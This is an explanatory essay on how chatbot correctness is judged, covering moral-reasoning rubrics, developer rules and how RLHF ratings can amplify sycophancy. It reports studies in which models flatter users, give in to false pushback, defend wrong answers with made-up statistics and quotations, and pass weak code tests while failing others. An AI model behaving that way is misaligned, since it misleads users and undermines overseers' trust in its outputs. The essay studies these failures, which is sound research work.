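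The audit's figure of 49.6% is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers wrote their questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots are also nearly two years old. The audit is better evidence of how they responded when pushed in this way. They expressed few doubts and declined to answer only two of 250 questions.

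### Whether a moral answer can be correct

A guest asks a chatbot whether he should force himself to eat an unappealing meal that his friend cooked to show she cares. The chatbot tells him to eat some of it. No statute or medical guideline applies, and philosophers disagree about whether such advice can be correct.

*Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. People who defended slavery seem to have been mistaken, which suggests that there was a moral fact they got wrong. But moral truths are hard to discover. Two thoughtful people can agree on every other fact about the meal and still disagree about what the guest should do, and no measurement would settle it. A realist may therefore believe that a moral question has a right answer without being able to write an answer key.

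*Expressivists* think that moral sentences express attitudes instead of describing facts. On this view, "Wasting food is wrong" expresses opposition to waste. This explains why people who sincerely make a moral judgement usually have some motivation to act on it. It would be odd to call waste wrong and feel no reluctance to waste anything. But the philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that someone who says "If wasting food is wrong, then throwing this meal away is wrong" doesn't express opposition to either act. Yet this sentence and "Wasting food is wrong" together entail that throwing the meal away is wrong. Validity is normally defined in terms of truth, so expressivists have to explain how an argument made of attitudes can be valid. They also have to explain what a chatbot's moral advice expresses if the chatbot has no attitudes.

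*Relativists* treat moral claims rather like Medicaid limits, as correct or incorrect relative to a society's moral code. This explains why people's moral views depend so much on where they grew up. But it also implies that, in a society whose code permitted slavery, a reformer who said that slavery was wrong would have been incorrect until enough people agreed with her.

On the *procedural* view, a moral answer is correct if it results from good reasoning, which considers everyone affected and weighs the reasons fairly. John Rawls used a procedure of this kind for principles of justice, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A judge can check the reasoning before anyone has agreed on the verdict. However, someone can reason carefully from cruel premises to a cruel conclusion, and ruling out those premises seems to need a moral standard that doesn't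 come from the procedure.

### Scoring the reasons and not only the verdict

*MoReBench* (2025) applies something like the procedural view. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The criteria include identifying the relevant considerations, explaining how they interact and giving useful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed every rubric.

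To find out whether the rubrics favoured one side, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions to 30 of the dilemmas. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is fairly good evidence that scores depend more on reasons than on verdicts, but it only covers dilemmas in which both sides are defensible. When one side is indefensible, such as poisoning the friend, a rubric shouldn't give both sides equal marks. Verdicts can also affect the score, because about 8% of the criteria require the answer to avoid illegal or harmful advice.

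Leading models met about 60% to 75% of the experts' criteria, after adjusting for weight. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores underrate the models, because the philosophers listed everything a good answer might mention while the models simply answered the question. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too. Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, while its ordinary answers covered 70.9%. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the test's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

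The comparison shows that the original scores partly measured how much a model chose to mention, but it is less convincing as evidence of good moral reasoning. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7% of the content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. If a weak model can do this so well, listing considerations is probably the easy part of moral reasoning. The guest already knows that honesty and his friend's feelings both matter, and he wants help deciding between them. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a sound answer is a separate and more advanced skill.

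### Rules that developers write for their models

Developers also publish their own rules. OpenAI's "Model Spec" and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company's models should behave. Such a document can make an output right or wrong by stipulation, as the rules of chess make a move legal or illegal.

Suppose a developer forbids its chatbot to state doses of medicine, and a nurse asks for the usual maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. "Four grams" is true and agrees with standard medical guidance, but it breaks the developer's rule. "I can't discuss doses" follows the rule but doesn't help the nurse. Someone judging these answers can record all of this without deciding whether the rule is good. Deciding that would require comparing the overdoses the rule might prevent with the treatment it might delay, even if the developer's instructions say the rule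 is good.

Written rules have a practical advantage, because models can be bad at working out unwritten ones. In debates staged by Wynn and colleagues, when a newcomer broke the other agents' hidden rule, their only punishment was to reply "No response." A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a leading model produced its replies. Adding a component to infer the rule helped a lot, but the results still varied greatly with the kind of rule. A model might do better with less arbitrary customs, but a hospital that expects its chatbot to follow the staff's unwritten customs would still be wise to write them down.

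A written rule still leaves some cases open. For example, a rule against stating doses doesn't settle whether a chatbot may read out the dose on a label in a photo a nurse sends. The developer can add a clause to cover this case, but whether it is right to refuse the nurse is still a moral question.

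## Using human feedback as a measure of correctness

A developer's written rules have no effect until training makes a model follow them, and much of that training relies on people's ratings. A person picks the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce more answers like it. If a user who suggested Sydney picks answer E, "Great question! It's Sydney, as you thought", the training rewards a false answer. Ratings might still be good evidence of correctness most of the time. A bolder view is that ratings are what make a model's answers correct.

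### How ratings change a model

RLHF usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. People compare the model's answers, and the developer combines their verdicts. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those verdicts. The developer then trains the original model on the reward model's scores.

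The reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one:

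$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Let $\pi_0$ stand for the language model's original probabilities and $\pi$ for its new ones. The last step looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much that movement reduces the total. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

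Suppose that a model gives only two answers to a question, a hesitant true one and a confident false one, and that it gives the false one 20% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the false answer, the loss is smallest when $\sigma$ of the difference in scores is 0.6, which means that

$$r_{\text{false}} - r_{\text{true}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of the false answer against the true one grow by a factor of

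$$e^{(r_{\text{false}} - r_{\text{true}})/0.1} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 58$$

The odds of the false answer therefore rise from 0.25 to 14.4, and its share rises from 20% to 94%. Small changes in the raters' majority change these results greatly.

| Raters who prefer the false answer | Factor applied to its odds | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1/58 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
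| 55% | 7.4 | 65% |
| 60% | 58 | 94% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the 60% majority would raise the share only to 27%. The result also depends on how often the model gave the false answer before training. A model that gave it once in a thousand times would end up giving it about 5% of the time. These figures describe the best possible policy, which training usually does not reach.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process increases *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. Comparing average scores is not enough to predict the increase. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with a user's mistake. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so crass that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers then have a slightly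 lower average score than the correction. But at a penalty weight of 0.1, training still increases agreement, because it nearly eliminates the crass answer and makes the other nine more likely.

They also tested public reward models on questions that each came with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Optimising for the score, by drawing more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

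### Whether ratings could make an answer correct

All this assumes that an answer can be false whatever raters think of it. Arai and Tsugawa, in a 2024 paper (revised in 2025), offer a different account for language models. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's *inferentialism*, the theory that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. For example, part of understanding "This apple is green" is knowing that it rules out "This apple is red". People who assert something take on a commitment, and other speakers keep track of who is committed to what and whether they are entitled to it, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. Arai and Tsugawa combine scorekeeping with a *consensus theory of truth*, on which the community of speakers determines what is true.

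Arai and Tsugawa conclude that correctness arises in the exchange between people and models, and their case is better than it may sound. A text-only model has no senses, so it learns about the world only through what people write and how they respond to its answers. If developers changed every "Apples are red" in the training text to "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would presumably say that apples are rainbow-colored. Human judges can't compare a sentence with the world independently of all their beliefs either, and someone who checks the capital of Australia in an atlas is relying on other people's claims. Ratings also seem to supply something that the training text lacks, because a bad rating is a *sanction*, which marks an answer as one that the model should not have given.

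Brandom himself distinguishes what people do from what is correct, and in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality* he contrasts theories that explain how people ought to use words with behaviourist theories. The 60% of raters who chose Sydney are evidence of how people behave, and the reward gap of 0.41 expresses the same proportion on another scale. The calculation would be the same whether those raters were right or wrong. Arai and Tsugawa respond to this problem with a distinction they trace to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, between people inside a practice, who follow its norms, and an observer outside it, who sees only regular behaviour. This may explain how a practice can be both normative and natural, but it doesn't explain how most of the people inside it could be wrong to choose Sydney.

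Raters think they can be mistaken. A rater who chose Sydney and later checked an atlas would say that she had been wrong, not that Sydney had been the right answer until she checked. If her approval had made the answer correct, she could not have been wrong. Arai and Tsugawa seem to need the same distinction between approval and correctness when they warn that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model through training data and ratings, since ratings could not distort truths that they themselves created.

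A natural reply is that an answer is correct if people would approve of it after looking into the matter fully. This handles the rater with the atlas, but it gives up the claim about RLHF, because actual ratings become evidence of what fully informed raters would approve. It also doesn't define a full investigation. If a full investigation is one that finds all the relevant facts, then correctness depends on those facts rather than on approval.

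Another reply is that the relevant community includes geographers, lawyers and the Australian government as well as a few hundred paid raters. That makes the consensus much more reliable, but it reduces the authority of the ratings in the same way, and whole communities have been wrong before. Brandom also thinks correctness requires more than consensus. He distinguishes what people take to be correct from what is correct, and in later work he holds that the world has a conceptual structure independent of us. Whether he can combine this with his social account of language is disputed. Jürgen Habermas, a sympathetic reader, doubts that Brandom's account of objectivity succeeds, as Brandom acknowledges in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*.

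RLHF has a further problem because most raters compare answers instead of judging whether each one is true. If a rater is asked which city is the capital of Australia and shown only "Sydney" and "Melbourne", they have to prefer one false answer to the other. The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question would leave the loss unchanged, and no particular score means "true". Developers could instead ask raters whether each answer is true. That would solve this problem, but the raters could still be wrong.

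Fenoglio would also question whether a rating is a sanction in Brandom's sense. In scorekeeping, each speaker holds the others to account. A chatbot's output prompts people to keep score, but on Fenoglio's view the chatbot keeps none. Arai and Tsugawa extend their account to models that rate one another with no humans present, but if Fenoglio is right, nobody is keeping score in that case.

### When a rating settles the matter

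Some questions have answers that depend on what people prefer. If a user prefers short replies without jokes, that style is right for her, and no further fact could show she is wrong. Coyne separates three roles raters can have. They can *extend* the developer's own judgements to new cases, provide *evidence* about something else, or exercise *authority* over how the system behaves. The wording of the question often determines which role they have.

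| Question to the rater | What makes the verdict right | Role of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these greetings would you rather get? | The rater's own taste | Settles it for that rater |
| Would most people here find this offensive? | The community's attitudes | Evidence |
| Which answer best fits company policy? | The developer's intentions | Evidence of what the developer would say |
| Is this answer true? | The facts | Evidence |
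| Should the system be allowed to say this? | The decision of a panel entitled to make it | Settles it, if the panel has that authority |

Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority of the last kind. A panel might have some if it represented the public and the developer had agreed to accept its decisions. Human decisions can even make factual claims true, as when an Act of Parliament chose the site of Australia's capital, but raters have no power to change which city is the capital.

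Developers have often left the raters' role unclear. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their InstructGPT models to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Yet their instructions asked raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, her own judgement or the community's standards. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate questions, so that liking an answer's tone doesn't count as evidence that its facts are right.

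Even for matters of taste, RLHF doesn't give each user what they prefer. If 60% of raters like jokes, the calculation in the first table shows that a model that joked in 20% of its replies could end up joking in 94% of them. The other 40% of users would get a style that doesn't suit them. Letting users choose their own settings would respect their preferences better than training on the majority's.

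Tone and belief can also change independently. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a short description of the user's background and personality. When people asked for personal advice, the models became more comforting but also more willing to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, they became warmer but more open to the user's position. A developer can therefore aim for a kind model that still disagrees, but a single overall rating is a poor way to get one.

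### What raters rewarded in the first studies

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how different errors affect a text's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten types of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also struggled to judge facts separately from general quality. They marked answers to a different question as less factual, although the truth of the claims did not depend on the question.

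In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They checked 300 texts themselves for each type of error and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Across all the texts, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This may simply be because good answers sound more assured, and the researchers admit that their own marks were not strictly unbiased. But the comparison suggests that the crowdworkers overlooked errors in confident prose that a careful reader could find.

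*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examines which features of an answer best predicted raters' choices in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons made by crowdworkers. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Other things being equal, raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers, so their choices reflected both truthfulness and a bias towards agreement.

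Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF made a model's answers harder to judge. They had 35 people judge answers to questions about a long passage, with up to three minutes per answer, and ten students judge programs, with up to ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

After RLHF with scores based on public votes, judges' approval of one question-answering model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the model's accuracy barely changed. The judges' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students who judged the programs spent slightly longer on those written after training, so laziness doesn't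 explain the increase in errors.

However, the training had serious faults. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* describes a partial replication by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll. They found that the reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was right. The model being trained received passages cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF.

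The replication covered only one of the three experiments and used no human judges. Even so, the original study is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence that human judges can be misled, because people accepted most of the model's persuasive wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. That finding holds whatever led the model to write those answers.

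### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results from trials with a small share of users.

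This is stronger evidence than a laboratory study would be that optimising for approval can make a widely used model worse. But it concerns people rating replies to their own messages, and ICLR Blogposts warns against assuming that paid raters have the same effect. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more than independent raters would, because people may believe the mistakes in prompts they wrote.

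### Measurements from 2026

Most studies of sycophancy count how often a model agrees with the user, even when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) first separates users' valid claims from their invalid ones. It uses three collections of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, public votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. A model judge scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

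| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three collections favoured agreement with valid factual claims. When users were in the wrong, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that took the user's side, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured those that didn't. The Chatbot Arena voters were judging replies to their own messages, which fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but the collections also contain different questions and answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't have a general preference for flattery and that the bias depends on who the raters are and what they see.

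Raters can also dislike an assistant for qualities that go with accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, an "objective" one told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four were about equally accurate on neutral questions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers right, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

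Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version lower on average than the strongly sycophantic one for respect (3.66 against 4.47). They also rated it lower than the ordinary version for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

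These people did not knowingly choose false answers, since the policy questions had no answer key and the accuracy test used other questions. The instructions also changed the assistant's manner, so people may have disliked its tone. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. Still, satisfaction scores can mislead anyone who uses them to choose the more accurate of two chatbots, since here they would have favored the less accurate one.

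Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three small open models at each stage of training. After the models had learned to follow instructions, but before preference training, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

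This does not refute Shapira and colleagues, who describe when ratings will amplify sycophancy, not how often they do. It does count against treating RLHF as the usual cause of sycophancy. The three models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a company that optimises hard for its own users' approval, as OpenAI briefly did, could get a different result. A judge may therefore see flattery in an answer even if no rater ever rewarded the model for it.

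### Other sources of reward

Developers can replace ordinary raters with experts, whose ratings are evidence about the facts of their field. This works better than hiring more of the same raters. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of three independent raters has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 65% of the time, and with 101 such raters this rises to about 98%. But if each has only a 40% chance, as in the example of the confident false answer, adding raters makes the majority less reliable, and with 101 it is right only about 2% of the time. Experts share fewer of the public's mistakes, though they can still disagree, as the physicians who marked medical answers did.

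Feedback from models is cheaper than feedback from people. In *constitutional AI*, developers write principles and a language model decides which of two answers fits them better, so the standard depends on how the model interprets the principles. To test how this can go wrong, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on marking schemes that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the schemes that emphasised the values. The effect is small, and values picked at random moved the rate in both directions, but it shows that a marking scheme that emphasises admirable values can reward inappropriate agreement.

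A model that supplies feedback can also pass on its own tendencies. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this by challenging models' answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with remarks such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Depending on which model generated the training comparisons, the trained model could become more likely to give in to these challenges, even though the comparisons were neutral. Removing human raters therefore doesn't guarantee removing their biases.

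The third option is to reward only answers that a program can check against a fixed standard, such as the recorded solution to an equation or a set of tests for code. In the example of two answers, suppose the program gives the true one a reward of 1 and the false one 0. With the same penalty weight of 0.1, the false answer's share falls from 20% to about 1 in 88,000. But if somebody has recorded the false answer as correct, its share rises to 99.98%, which is higher than it was with the misled raters.

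Tests can also be too easy. To imitate hurried human judges, Wen and colleagues based the reward on only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The resulting models often wrote programs that passed every test the students thought of but failed others. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

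Checkable rewards do not cover most of what people ask, and success in mathematics needn't carry over to the rest. For example, Yang and colleagues found that a model called OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions on philosophy, politics and language research 79.6% of the time after it had learned to follow instructions, 81.8% after training on preferences, and 93.5% after a final stage of training on checkable answers. Another model, Tülu 3, went from 92.0% to 93.5% at that final stage. Yang and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the final stage clearly didn't stop the models from agreeing with users.

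### What the other checks would have caught

Fewer than 1% of the texts that Hosking and colleagues studied had grammar or spelling errors, so a grammar check would have found almost nothing wrong with the answers that misled people. The polished writing was one reason the factual errors were hard to see.

Looking up each claim would have caught those factual errors, whatever the tone. It would also have caught the wrong answers that models switched to under pressure in Naveed and Fain's test. A judge in that test needs only the final answer and the facts, because a user who repeats a mistake more firmly gives no new evidence.

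Checking the justification can catch errors that a hurried judge may not be able to look up. One of Wen and colleagues' models defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, presented in what looked like long quotations. The evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as a reason. Searching the passage for the quoted words would have revealed the problem in a few seconds. Other wrong answers rested on subtle mistakes about cause and effect, which evaluators might have caught by writing out the premises and the conclusion.

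Flattery needs a slightly different test, since there may be no fact to look up about how good a poem is. A judge can ask for feedback twice, once with the user's remark "I really like this" and once without it. Naveed and Fain made this comparison for arguments, mathematical work and poems. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini was more positive with the remark in 94.7% of cases, excluding ties. The remark is not evidence of the work's quality, so the extra praise is unjustified, even if the author deserves it.

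Once an answer has passed these checks, ratings can help choose its wording. A user who guessed that Sydney is Australia's capital may prefer "It's Canberra, though plenty of people guess Sydney" to "Wrong. It's Canberra." Both replies are true, so her preference is a good reason to give her the first.
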